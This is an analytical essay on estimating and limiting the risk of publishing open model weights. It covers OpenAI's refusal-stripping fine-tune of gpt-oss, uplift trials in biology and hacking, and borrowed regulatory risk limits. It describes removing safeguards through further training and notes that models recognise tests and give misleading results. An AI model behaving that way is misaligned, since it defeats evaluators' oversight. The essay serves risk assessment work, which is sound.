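Before a developer can decide how many additional attacks to accept, it needs an estimate of how many its release would cause. A test score is only the start. The developer also has to work out what the model can do after someone modifies it, how much that helps a person, how many people would try, how often they would succeed, and how much harm each success would do. For one kind of attack, the last three steps combine as:

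**expected deaths a year = attempts a year × chance of success × deaths per success**

Marginal risk is how much a release changes this figure. Researchers have measured what modified models can do and how much they help people, though often imprecisely. Estimates of how many attempts there will be, how often they will succeed outside a laboratory and how many deaths will result are still mostly guesses.

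### OpenAI's attempt to make gpt-oss dangerous

Developers of open models used to report mainly how often a model refused dangerous requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that refusal rates are measured on the version the developer releases, while a determined attacker would use a modified one. They therefore made a copy of gpt-oss-120b as dangerous as they could before OpenAI, where they worked, published the original weights.

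The team imagined an attacker with expertise in machine learning and at least a million dollars to spend on computing, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. Further training cut refusals to nearly 0% without reducing the model's general abilities. The team then trained two versions to be as capable as possible, one in biology, with access to a web browser, and the other in hacking. It kept both versions private.

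For comparison, the team tested three open models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking) and a version of OpenAI's closed model o3 that did not refuse requests. Four of the biology tests were OpenAI's own versions, and four came from SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit.

| Biology test | What it measures | Modified gpt-oss compared with open models | Compared with o3 |
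|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit Knowledge | Practical know-how that is hard to find in writing | About equal to Kimi K2 | One point better |
| ProtocolQA | Finding errors in laboratory instructions | Slightly better than DeepSeek | Worse |
| Gryphon Free Response | Long answers about the stages of creating a biological threat | Within noise of all three | Worse |
| TroubleshootingBench | Explaining why an experiment failed, using unpublished procedures | Significantly better | Worse |
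| SecureBio's four tests, on average | Knowledge of pathogens, virology and molecular biology | 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek with a browser | Similar |

*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* reports a 1.2-point shortfall against o3. That figure does not match the one-point lead on Tacit Knowledge, and may be for a version without the extra biology training.

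On the Gryphon test, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the modified one beat the human experts' score of about 20%. Testing only the released version would have missed this ability. On ProtocolQA, however, even the modified model did worse than experts.

OpenAI roughly halved the amount of biology in several of gpt-oss's training datasets, but the model still did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability trained without this reduction. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* reports that other teams have greatly reduced dangerous biological knowledge by filtering training data, so the details of the filtering probably matter. A developer therefore can't assume that filtering worked without testing the model.

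The extra training made little difference to gpt-oss's hacking ability. The team trained the model on 264 puzzles that require breaking into a program to find hidden text, then tested it on harder puzzles written for professionals. The improvement was small enough to be due to chance, and the model still scored below o3. In five simulated networks, every model scored 0% unless it received hints. The team estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each professional puzzle to solve 75% of them at least once. A well-funded attacker could make that many attempts on a private copy of the software, but hundreds of failures on a live system would probably attract attention.

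Under OpenAI's safety policy, a model reaches the "High" capability threshold in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats, beyond what they could get otherwise. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results and concluded that the modified model did not reach the High threshold in biology or hacking. The model's small lead over existing open models also counted in favour of release.

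OpenAI's gpt-oss may have been only slightly below the High threshold. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below High, but by August 2025 it was already treating a newer product, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology. Scoring similarly to o3 therefore shows that gpt-oss was below the threshold, but not by how much.

OpenAI's comparison with other open models probably overstated what gpt-oss added, because OpenAI did not modify those models in the same way. But OpenAI may have underestimated what gpt-oss could do, because it used small training sets and simple tools, and an attacker could try to restore the knowledge it had filtered out.

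### What "within noise" can show

Suppose a new model answers 62% of 200 questions correctly and an existing one answers 60%. Assuming the two sets of answers are independent, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 8 points worse to 12 points better. A developer could truthfully call the new model "within noise" of the old one even if its true lead was 10 points. Reporting the top of the range would be more informative, because readers could then decide whether a 12-point lead is acceptable.

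A standard formula gives the number of questions needed for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between two scores, p₁ and p₂, at the usual 5% significance level:

**questions per model ≈ 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²**

A tester needs about 385 questions per model to distinguish a score of 50% from 60%, and about 9,800 to distinguish 50% from 52%. Asking both models the same questions reduces these numbers, but detecting a two-point difference usually still requires thousands. OpenAI's TroubleshootingBench comparison used 52 questions, so it could reliably detect only a large lead.

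Results across several tests can be more informative than any one of them. If two models were equally good, the new one would be ahead on at least seven of eight independent tests only about 3.5% of the time. A developer whose model is slightly ahead on seven of the eight should therefore suspect a real lead, even if each result is within noise. Biology tests overlap in what they measure, so the evidence is weaker than it would be from independent tests, but it is still a reason to publish all the results together.

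Two models with the same score can also differ in how dangerous they are. Wallace and colleagues note that one may be easier to run or fine-tune, or may make up false information less often.

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* treats testing modified models as necessary for judging the real-world risk of an open release, and lists better testing methods as an unsolved problem. It adds that even fine-tuning for harmless purposes can bring out dangerous behaviour. OpenAI's study covered deliberate modification by an expert. A fuller assessment would also test the effects of customisation by ordinary businesses.

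Later tests of GLM-5.2 by AISI and of GLM-5.3 by Anthropic show that the hacking results became outdated within about a year. These tests differ from OpenAI's, so nobody can calculate a rate of progress from them, but the zero scores of 2025 clearly no longer describe the best open models. But progress has been uneven. In *Beyond Automation* (2026), a November study of how AI changes penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a system), an AI agent working without human help did not gain a foothold on any machine inside the target network.

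### How much a model helps a person

In early 2025, the AI model o3 did better than 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models. This score doesn't measure how well a person could understand the model's advice and carry it out, as an attacker would have to. To measure uplift, the improvement in people's performance from using AI, researchers randomly assign people to work with or without access to AI and compare how well the two groups do.

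Active Site, a nonprofit, ran the largest such trial in a biology laboratory from June to August 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, in which 153 people with almost no laboratory experience spent up to 39 four-hour sessions on tasks that resemble steps in building a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use only the internet. The others could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. These models ran without the filters that normally screen for dangerous requests, which makes the trial more relevant to open weights. The staff who assessed the results did not know who had used AI.

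Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of these success rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI might have cut the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubled it. On growing cells, the easiest of the core tasks, 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without, a difference that was not quite statistically significant. The researchers later combined results from all the tasks and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by 1.4, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

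The trial is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not make novices five or ten times more successful, but it is much weaker evidence about whether they doubled the success rate. The researchers planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Because so few people finished, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

The AI group did get further. At 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, more people in the AI group succeeded than in the other group. They might have finished more often with more time. But people who used AI more did not do better at growing cells, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. This suggests that novices needed to watch someone do the work.

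Bad advice was another problem. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, went back to the AI group's conversations and laboratory notebooks for a task that involved joining pieces of DNA. They found that only 29 people had used both the right pieces and the right method in their last attempt, and 12 of them (41%) succeeded. Clumsy laboratory work had seemed to be the main obstacle because the original records suggested that 56 people had chosen the right pieces, but many had requested extra pieces and then used the wrong ones.

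Models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants in the trial. If better advice had led all 60 people who requested materials to the right pieces and method, and 41% had succeeded, there would have been about 25 successes instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, because people who chose correctly may also have been more careful in the laboratory. Even so, the trial's results are not a reason to feel reassured about the models available now.

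AI helps novices much more on biology tasks done entirely at a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices problems that could take up to 13 hours. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. The study was less rigorous than Active Site's because ten participants alternated between working with and without AI instead of being randomly assigned. The models alone often did better than novices using them, so people with more practice using AI might gain more.

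AISI has obtained more worrying results. Non-experts using AI were almost five times as likely to write a workable plan for recreating a virus as those using only the internet, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*. AISI also found that novices could succeed at hard laboratory tasks with AI, but measuring how much the AI contributed would require a comparison with similar people working without it.

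AISI commissioned RAND, a research institute, to run a trial on hacking. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest et al., 2026) reports the results. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people were asked to carry out three simulated attacks. Almost nobody completed the harder attacks, with or without AI. On the easiest, the completion rate with AI was 18 percentage points higher for novices and 5 points higher for people with technical skills, but the effects on completing whole attacks were generally not statistically significant.

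| Trial | Participants | Comparison | Effect of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues, laboratory biology | 153 novices | Internet only | Core tasks: 0.79 times the success rate (0.24 to 2.62) |
| Zhang and colleagues, biology at a computer | 57 novices | Internet only | 4.16 times the accuracy (2.63 to 6.87) |
| Aguirre and colleagues, hacking | 157 novices and technical people | No AI | Easiest attack: 18 points for novices, 5 for technical people |

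In the hacking trial, half of the people with AI had a request refused, and 40% of those needed three or more follow-ups. Users of an open model could remove the refusals, so the trial may have underestimated how much a similarly capable open model would help.

All three trials probably left out some of the people who matter most. The September review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that people with basic university training in biology may gain more than complete novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. Active Site excluded anyone with more than two weeks' experience in the relevant laboratory work.

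### The control group fixes the baseline

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) criticizes the term "uplift study" for specifying neither a study's design nor exactly what it estimates. The measured uplift depends on what the control group may use. Active Site blocked its control group from using language models, so its trial measured the combined effect of the leading models against a pre-AI baseline. A developer that wants to know how much its own release would add to existing open models should give the control group access to those models.

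The difference would then usually be much smaller, so the trial would need more people. The formula for test questions also gives the number of people needed in each group. Suppose 5% of novices complete a task with the internet alone, 10% with existing open models, and 11% with a new model. Detecting the full effect of AI, from 5% to 11%, would take about 320 people in each group. Detecting the new model's contribution, from 10% to 11%, would take about 14,700 in each group. At Active Site's 156 hours per person, the second trial would take about 4.6 million hours of work.

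A developer that relies on marginal risk can almost never measure the uplift from one release directly. It can compare the new model's test scores with those of existing models, then estimate how much a higher score helps people from a trial comparing AI users with people who have only the internet. The second step involves guesswork, since an AI that outscored 94% of virologists made no clear difference to novices in the laboratory.

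Trials are also slow. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT*, by someone who helped run Active Site's trial, says that rigorous long-term studies do not fit commercial release schedules. It recommends running a new trial about every six months to check what test scores mean in practice, and says the main barrier is a shortage of skilled staff, more than cost.

### From uplift to deaths

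Suppose 20 groups a year attempt a biological attack, each has a 1-in-10,000 chance of success, and each success kills a million people. That gives 20 × 0.0001 × 1,000,000 = 2,000 expected deaths a year. If AI multiplies the chance of success by 1.4, it adds about 800 deaths a year. At the ends of Active Site's interval, 0.74 and 2.62, the change ranges from about 500 fewer deaths to 3,200 more. If there are 200 groups instead of 20, all these death figures are ten times larger, and no laboratory trial can measure how many groups there are.

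Developers can count downloads, and *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* reports more than three million a month for gpt-oss-120b. But one person may download a model many times, and a download does not show what the user intends to do. The absence of past attacks puts only a loose upper limit on their probability. If a kind of attack has not happened in 50 years, its yearly probability could still be as high as 6%, because at that rate there would be about a 5% chance of seeing none (0.94⁵⁰).

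Developers often leave their assumptions about attackers unstated. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* proposes that they specify six attributes before testing: technical skill, knowledge of the subject, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. This would show which attackers a finding applies to, though not how many of them exist. For example, a trial designed around unpaid amateurs has little bearing on the risk from a group with a laboratory and five years to work.

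Without data, researchers have asked forecasters to estimate the risk. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 people with a record of accurate forecasts, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. They asked how likely people were to cause, by accident or on purpose, an outbreak in 2028 that kills at least 100,000 people or does $1 trillion in damage. The median estimate was 0.3%, and the middle half of the answers ranged from 0.005% to 1%, a factor of 200.

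The forecasters then considered a future trial in which 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it. Their median estimate of the outbreak risk rose from 0.3% to 0.7%. The estimated risk slightly more than doubled with a fivefold uplift in the laboratory, presumably because an outbreak depends on many factors besides novices' skill.

These answers are informed guesses. Before seeing Active Site's results, the median forecaster expected 27% of the AI group to succeed, about five times the true figure, and the median virologist expected 40%. These errors are a reason for caution about risk models that rely on expert judgement, though the groups were too small to prove that virologists are worse forecasters.

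A post on an AI safety forum puts the cost of releasing open models that significantly help amateurs make biological weapons at about 100,000 expected deaths a year. Very different assumptions lead to the same total:

| Added chance of an attack each year | Average deaths per attack | Added expected deaths a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 million | 100,000 |
| 1% | 10 million | 100,000 |
| 0.4% | 25 million | 100,000 |

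The last row uses the forecasters' increase from 0.3% to 0.7%. If the average outbreak killed 100,000 people, the same increase would add 400 expected deaths a year, so the assumed severity alone changes the answer by a factor of 250. The average is also very sensitive to the worst case. If nine outbreaks in ten killed 100,000 people and the tenth killed 250 million, the average would be about 25 million, and the tenth would account for more than 99% of the expected deaths.

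The estimate also applies only if the model significantly helps amateurs. Active Site's trial did not show this for mid-2025 models, though newer models may well help that much. The marginal risk of one release may also be smaller than the whole increase. If closed models and existing open models would cause 80% of the increase anyway, a new release would add 20,000 of the 100,000 deaths.

I'd still take a figure in the tens of thousands seriously.

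Even if the estimate were ten times too high, thousands of expected deaths a year would weigh heavily against the benefits of a release.

Monetary estimates for cybercrime rest on firmer data, because attacks are common and victims report some of their losses. Suppose 2,000 amateurs a year try an easy attack, 10% succeed, and each success costs $100,000. If AI raises the success rate by 18 percentage points, as it did for novices in the easiest hacking task, it adds 360 successes and $36 million in damage. But Aguirre and colleagues found the largest effect at the start of an attack, where AI seemed to give novices basic skills and the motivation to continue, so AI might also encourage more people to try. If attempts rise to 3,000, successes rise from 200 to 840, and the added damage is $64 million. The researchers recommend a shared database that links misuse of AI to actual cyberattacks,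 which could help replace the guess about attempts with data.

### What could serve as a safety factor

Toxicologists often start from a cautious confidence limit and divide by 100 to allow for differences between animals and people and among people. An analyst of open weights could likewise start from the upper limit on uplift. For a typical task in Active Site's trial, that means using 2.6 instead of 1.4. As with the benchmark dose, this would reward developers for running larger trials.

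The analyst would then adjust the trial's result for newer models. Their better advice might have doubled the number of successes in the DNA task, which suggests multiplying the result of a year-old trial by about two. Doubling 2.6 gives 5.2, close to the fivefold uplift that led forecasters to more than double their estimate of outbreak risk. One task in one trial is weak evidence for a general factor, but repeating the trial every six months would show how quickly results go out of date.

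Another factor would cover users more skilled than the participants. Setting it would require trials with trained biologists, and GovAI recommends that researchers start piloting these now. The difference between a trial and a real attack is harder to allow for, because nobody yet knows whether trials overestimate or underestimate AI's real-world effect. Active Site gave its participants a laboratory and materials, which an attacker would have to obtain, but an attacker could also spend longer than the trial's eight weeks.

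The factor for modification would be the easiest to check. OpenAI recorded how capable its team could make gpt-oss before release, and anyone can now download the model and try to do better. If researchers repeated this for 20 open models a year after release, they could see how often the developer's estimate had been too low, and by how much. If the best modified version of 19 of the 20 models solved no more than 1.5 times as many tasks as the developer had predicted, a factor of 1.5 would have covered 95% of past cases. Developers could then use that factor until a new method of modification made these results obsolete.

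## Whether numerical risk limits carry over to model weights

Once a developer has a cautious estimate of what a release adds, it needs a limit to compare the estimate with. Regulators of food, chemicals and radiation already have several, and borrowing one would save a long argument. A dye, a factory and a reactor may each add a small risk to people's lives. Publishing a model's weights also adds a risk, so perhaps the same number could show whether the addition is small enough. The argument needs six premises:

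1. Someone can estimate the added risk.
2. The harm falls on many people in small, independent amounts.
3. Nobody adapts to the limit.
4. Regulators can correct a mistake.
5. Someone can weigh the benefits against the risk.
6. A legitimate body sets the level.

No older industry meets all six premises. For example, nobody can observe the harm from 10 microsieverts of radiation, and the risks a reactor accident poses to different people aren't independent. A premise that fails for model weights is therefore a serious problem only if the borrowed limit depends on it.

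### Estimating the added risk

Many experts doubt the first premise. In autumn 2024, 166 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society rated 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree) for *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025). They gave an average of 1.23 to the statement that unreliable methods of estimating risk make thresholds hard to set and apply. Koessler and colleagues add that no single party has all the necessary information, because companies know what their models can do, while governments hold the intelligence about who might attack and how skilled they are.

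In February 2025, AISI and the OECD discussed the problem with AI developers and people from the nuclear and aviation industries. *Insights from the AI Action Summit*, a post on the OECD's AI blog that does not give the organisation's official view, reports a disagreement under the heading "Beware the analogy". Some participants said that advanced AI is too new, changes too fast and has too many uses for anyone to set limits as precise as those for aircraft. Others replied that nuclear power was also new when people began to discuss its thresholds.

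Nuclear engineers could estimate the risk of a meltdown before one happened because they knew roughly how often pumps, valves and generators failed and could combine those rates. Nobody has similar records of how often terrorists fail to grow a pathogen, so this method is harder to apply to the release of model weights.

Koessler and colleagues suggest a comparable breakdown for biological attacks, with separate assessors for each stage: having the idea, acquiring the pathogen, growing more of it, preparing it as a weapon and releasing it. This would make it harder for a company to bias the overall estimate towards the result it wants. But small errors at each stage can compound. If assessors estimate that a model makes each of the five stages 10% more likely to succeed, they will calculate that the whole attack becomes 61% more likely (1.1⁵ = 1.61). If the true figure is 20% at each stage,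 the attack actually becomes 149% more likely (1.2⁵ = 2.49).

*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, from the University of California, Berkeley, suggests that developers handle such uncertainty by comparing the threshold with either the average estimate or the top of its confidence interval. If the interval overlaps the threshold, they should run a larger study. The top of the interval is the better choice for weights, for the same reason that toxicologists start from a cautious limit on the benchmark dose. Even a poor estimate can show whether the risk is acceptable if it is far enough from the threshold.

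### Model M against the regulators' numbers

Releasing the hypothetical open-weight model M would raise the yearly chance of an attack that kills a million people from 0.40% to 0.42%. The extra 0.02 percentage points come to 200 expected deaths a year. Among 8 billion people, that is an added yearly risk of 2.5 in 100 million for the average person, or 1.75 in a million over 70 years.

| Limit | What it allows | What M adds | Result |
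|---|---|---|---|
| HSE, broadly acceptable risk to one person | 1 in a million a year | 1 in 40 million a year | Passes by a factor of 40 |
| Radiation exemption, risk to one person | 1 in 2 million a year | 1 in 40 million a year | Passes by a factor of 20 |
| EPA, risk to the most exposed person | 1 in 10,000 per lifetime | 1.75 in a million per lifetime | Passes by a factor of 57 |
| FDA, negligible cancer risk | 1 in a million per lifetime | 1.75 in a million per lifetime | Fails by a factor of 1.75 |
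| IAEA's former test for collective dose | 0.05 expected deaths a year | 200 expected deaths a year | Fails by a factor of 4,000 |
| HSE, disasters, extended to a million deaths | 1 in 100 million a year | 1 in 5,000 a year | Fails by a factor of 20,000 |

The last row starts from HSE's limit of one in 5,000 a year for accidents that kill 50 or more people, and assumes that the permitted frequency falls in proportion to the number of deaths. A million deaths is 20,000 times 50, so the limit becomes one in 100 million a year. M raises the annual probability of a disaster that kills a million people by one in 5,000, the same frequency that HSE tolerates for 50 deaths.

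A developer can correctly say that M meets a "one in a million" limit only if the limit is yearly rather than lifetime. Both limits are lenient because they divide the harm among 8 billion people. A release would reach the yearly limit only if it added 8,000 expected deaths a year. To add that many, M would have to triple the chance of the attack, from 0.40% to 1.20%.

Expressing harm as a risk per person makes sense for cancers from a food dye, but not for an attack that could overwhelm hospitals and governments at the same time. It therefore doesn't suit the harms that dominate the debate about releasing model weights. It works better for fraud and fake sexual images, and a regulator could reasonably limit the added risk of those per person.

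One answer is to use regulators' limits for disasters, but these vary enormously. Koessler and colleagues cite a review of limits on accidents that kill 1,000 people, in which the frequency regulators consider acceptable ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion a year. British rules on transporting dangerous substances treat such an accident as unacceptable only above one in 10,000 a year. Even that limit would fall to one in 10 million a year if it were extended to a million deaths in the same way as HSE's, and M would exceed it 2,000-fold.

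HSE's criterion, however, was designed for single industrial sites, and M would affect the whole world. Even without AI tools, the yearly chance of the attack in this example was 0.20%, which is 200,000 times the extended limit. A regulator could try to correct for scale. Suppose a typical site endangers 100,000 people, and each group of that size gets its own allowance. The world contains 80,000 such groups, so the limit rises to one in 1,250 a year, and M passes by a factor of four.

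This correction defeats most of the criterion's purpose because it lets the permitted frequency of a disaster grow with the number of people exposed, which turns a limit on disasters back into a limit on individual risk. But the uncorrected figure is not reliable either, since nobody designed it for a hazard that reaches every country. It is best read as a warning that meeting an individual risk limit does little to show that the overall risk is acceptable.

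The choice of limit matters more here than errors in the estimate. Suppose M's true risk could be up to 14 times higher or lower than the estimated 0.02 points. That is about a 200-fold range, similar to the range covered by the middle half of forecasters' answers about outbreaks. M would still pass the first three limits and fail the last two, and only the result under the FDA's limit could change.

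### Attackers, developers and models that adapt

The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* notes that developers and government AI institutes now treat a major AI-enabled terrorist attack as a credible concern. People who want to cause harm look for a way around restrictions. Suppose a group has a 1-in-10,000 chance of success with M and a 1-in-50,000 chance with the next-best model. If M is withheld, the group switches to the other model, so the risk falls by four-fifths rather than to zero. This makes the estimate harder, but an analyst can allow for it by assuming that attackers always take the best remaining route.

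Aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight-hours is less helpful here than the industry's safety record suggests, because it covers faults in the aircraft, not hijackings. According to the Berkeley recommendations, the US aviation regulator tries to prevent misuse mainly through access control, staff screening and protection against unauthorised activity. A developer can do something similar by checking its customers if it hosts the model, but not if it publishes the weights.

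Developers may adapt to a limit too. In the survey by Schuett and colleagues, the concern that companies might downplay risks to stay within a threshold averaged 1.44. If a rule barred the release of any model that scored above 50% on a 200-question virology test, a developer could remove the training documents behind those questions and lower its model's score from 60% to 45%, while the model remained almost as useful to someone with different questions. Toxicologists largely solved a milder version of this problem with the benchmark dose. An AI regulator could keep its questions secret and use outside testers, an approach the surveyed experts favoured if the testers were accredited.

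Unlike rats, models can also recognise tests and produce misleading results. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a body of 40 experts that the UN General Assembly set up, reports that leading systems are getting better at this. In the panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), panel member Qinghua Lu says that safeguards from aviation, medicine and cybersecurity are a useful start but may not be enough as AI agents become more capable and harder to monitor.

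### Mistakes after publication

Older industries often learned from disasters. Behrens and Özcan's *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds* gives the example of US federal dams, which had no safety guidelines until 1978, two years after the Teton Dam failed. A regulator that finds its limit was too loose can close a plant or take a dye off the market, but it cannot take back published weights.

Banning a dye or a factory's emissions stops new exposure, although it can't reverse past emissions or cancers already caused. A published model, however, goes on adding risk for as long as attackers find it useful. Suppose regulators discover after two years that they should never have approved M. If M were hosted and equally dangerous, they could withdraw it after 400 expected deaths. If its weights were public and stayed useful to attackers for ten years, the total would be 2,000. The yearly limit for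 open weights would have to be five times stricter to keep the expected deaths from a wrong approval the same.

The surveyed experts strongly supported regular checks on whether systems exceed thresholds. For open weights, such checks could improve later release decisions but could not reverse a release that had already happened. The UN panel describes a related dilemma for policymakers, who need evidence to act but may get it too late. Koessler and colleagues recommend larger safety margins for more severe and irreversible harms.

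Experts disagreed about whether open models need separate thresholds. Respondents from private companies leaned against them (−0.42) and everyone else leaned towards them (0.52), although private-sector respondents were only about a fifth of those who stated their sector. A limit on risk could avoid part of this dispute, because the same maximum number of expected deaths could apply to open and closed models. The risk estimate for open models would account for their longer exposure and weaker safeguards.

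### Deriving a capability threshold from a risk limit

These problems are too serious for a borrowed risk limit to decide a release by itself. A risk threshold could still help set a capability threshold, as Koessler and colleagues recommend. They want companies to choose the risk threshold before seeing a risk estimate, because a company that sees the estimate first will be tempted to decide that the risk is acceptable.

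Suppose a regulator lets one release add at most 20 expected deaths a year from biological attacks. In the earlier example, with 20 groups a year, the existing total is 2,000 expected deaths, so the new model may raise the chance of success by at most 1% of its current value. No realistic trial could detect an uplift that small, so the regulator would have to ask experts which abilities would help a group that much. One might be diagnosing a failed experiment that no published paper describes. The regulator would then set the capability threshold below that level. This still relies on judgement, but the experts know what they are trying to achieve, and the regulator can lower the threshold if attempts prove more common than expected.

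An AI regulator also has to define which hazards the 20 deaths cover. American rules for rocket launches used to allow a risk of 30 in a million for each of three hazards: debris, toxic gas and blast. A single limit of 100 in a million for all three later replaced these, leaving the total almost unchanged. An AI regulator that kept the limit of 20 deaths for biology and added another 20 for hacking would double the total.

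A numerical limit also depends on the period over which harm is counted. Koessler and colleagues consider 12 months, to match the business year, but note that a biological weapon may take several years to develop. A 12-month limit could miss most of the harm from weights that stay public indefinitely.

The Berkeley recommendations directly suggest a capability threshold for models intended for open release, well below the level of human experts and perhaps at half that level. They also advise leaving unreliable safeguards out of some thresholds. Human experts scored about 20% on the Gryphon test, so half their level would be about 10%, which OpenAI's modified gpt-oss would have exceeded.

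A halfway rule is easy to check, but a regulator who applied it to written tests now would have to forbid some models no more capable than ones already in circulation. This fits the view in the Berkeley recommendations that earlier releases should not justify new ones. However, the rule would reduce the danger less while attackers could still use the older models.

The surveyed experts gave similar, moderate support to three ways of choosing a risk threshold: expert opinion (0.63), limits from other industries (0.61) and cost-benefit analysis (0.59). They also tended to agree (0.82) that limits from other industries might not apply to AI. These answers are compatible if an AI regulator borrows other industries' methods but works out its own numbers.

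### What the benefits could justify

M fails the limits on disasters, so its developer can't dismiss the risk as negligible and has to show that the benefits justify it. The developer could start by putting a price on the harm. The NRC's guidance on radiation implies spending about $10 million to prevent one cancer death. At that rate, 200 expected deaths cost $2 billion a year, or 25 cents for each person on Earth. A good free model could easily seem worth that.

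But the developer arrived at 200 deaths by comparing M with a world that already has open models, so it has to measure the benefits against the same baseline. If it counts only the danger M adds, it should count only the benefit M adds, not the value of everything people do with M. Suppose all open models together are worth $40 billion a year, and M makes them 2% more useful. M's added benefit is then $800 million a year, well short of $2 billion.

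Benefits are also hard to measure. Maritime regulators borrowed aviation's ratio of benefits to deaths, and used company revenue to measure the benefits. Koessler and colleagues object that revenue would miss many of AI's benefits, such as basic scientific advances. Weights that anyone can download free may also bring in no revenue. Savings would be a better measure. If 50,000 organisations each saved $10,000 a year by running M instead of paying for a closed model, the measured benefit would be $500 million a year.

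**Defensive use** is the easiest benefit to include because it can reduce the harm in question. If M helped attackers cause $3 billion in cybercrime losses a year and helped defenders prevent $4 billion, publishing it would lower total losses by $1 billion a year. The argument is weaker if the main danger is biological, since repairing software does not stop a pathogen. The developer should also not count defensive benefits that it could have achieved by giving selected defenders access to a hosted model. The same applies to research benefits, since laboratories that pass a security check could do many experiments under controlled access. However, other laboratories might never get that access, and some researchers need a copy that no company can alter or withdraw.

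The benefit of **dispersed power** is harder to quantify. The UN panel warns that concentrating AI in a few companies and countries could enable authoritarian capture, which supports Seger's case for open models. Suppose M lowered the yearly chance of one company or government gaining lasting, unaccountable control by 0.01 percentage points. If such control were as bad as 2 million deaths, the reduction would offset M's 200 expected deaths (0.0001 × 2,000,000 = 200). Many people would consider such control far worse than that. But nobody has evidence for the 0.01 figure, and a developer could choose whatever figure justified the release.

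Publishing weights also spreads only some of the power. The panel cites estimates that the United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's top 500 AI supercomputers and China 15%. The owners of those machines can do far more with a published model than a small company can.

Benefits could justify a larger increase in risk in some cases, most plausibly for a model whose main danger is hacking and whose defensive uses depend on wide distribution. Koessler and colleagues argue that anyone setting a threshold should always consider benefits, even if nobody may cite them later to justify exceeding it. A regulator could do this by setting a looser limit for hacking than for biology and holding every developer to both, which would give companies less opportunity to inflate the benefits of each new model.

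### Who may accept the risk

In nuclear power, food, medicine and aviation, government agencies commonly decide how much risk is acceptable, and companies must show that their products are safe enough. Behrens and Özcan contrast this with AI, where developers mostly govern themselves. Few of the experts surveyed defended that arrangement, and the statement that companies alone should set thresholds scored −1.43, the lowest of all 98 statements. Leaving the decision to governments alone scored −0.42, while panels that also included companies, researchers, civil society and affected people scored 1.08. But about two-thirds of the respondents who gave their location lived in the United States, Britain, France or Canada, so the survey provides little evidence of what people elsewhere want.

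In *Guardrails for growth* (November 2026), the British Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee concluded that the government, accountable to Parliament, must ultimately decide which AI risks to accept. The committee listed missing risk thresholds and weak safeguards for irreversible releases among ten gaps in British policy. It also acknowledged that American and Chinese companies, outside British jurisdiction, develop most of the leading models. Parliament could therefore set a limit for M and still have no way to stop a foreign developer from publishing M.

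The developer's home country has more control but less reason to be careful. The United States has about 4% of the world's people, so if M's harm were spread evenly, only eight or nine of the 200 expected deaths a year would be American. A regulator that counted only those deaths could approve a release more than 20 times as harmful as a regulator that counted all deaths could.

Countries already choose their own limits for hazards that can cross borders. Behrens and Özcan report that international nuclear safety standards are mostly non-binding, and that France's threshold for reactor failure is stricter than the American one. But a government that sets a loose limit for reactors endangers its own citizens most, whereas published weights reach every country at once. When the NRC tried to exempt small radiation risks in 1990, Americans objected to bearing a risk they had not chosen, and they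 could complain to Congress. But people in Lagos or Jakarta have no vote in the country that lets a developer publish M.

People abroad would also share the benefits, and some might gain more than Americans because they can't afford a closed model. The UN panel says that most countries depend on AI systems they cannot build, inspect or fully adapt to local needs. Open weights would make inspection and adaptation easier. A rich country that blocked M's release would also be making a choice for people who had no say in it. The lack of consent is therefore a reason to involve other countries in the decision, not to refuse every release.

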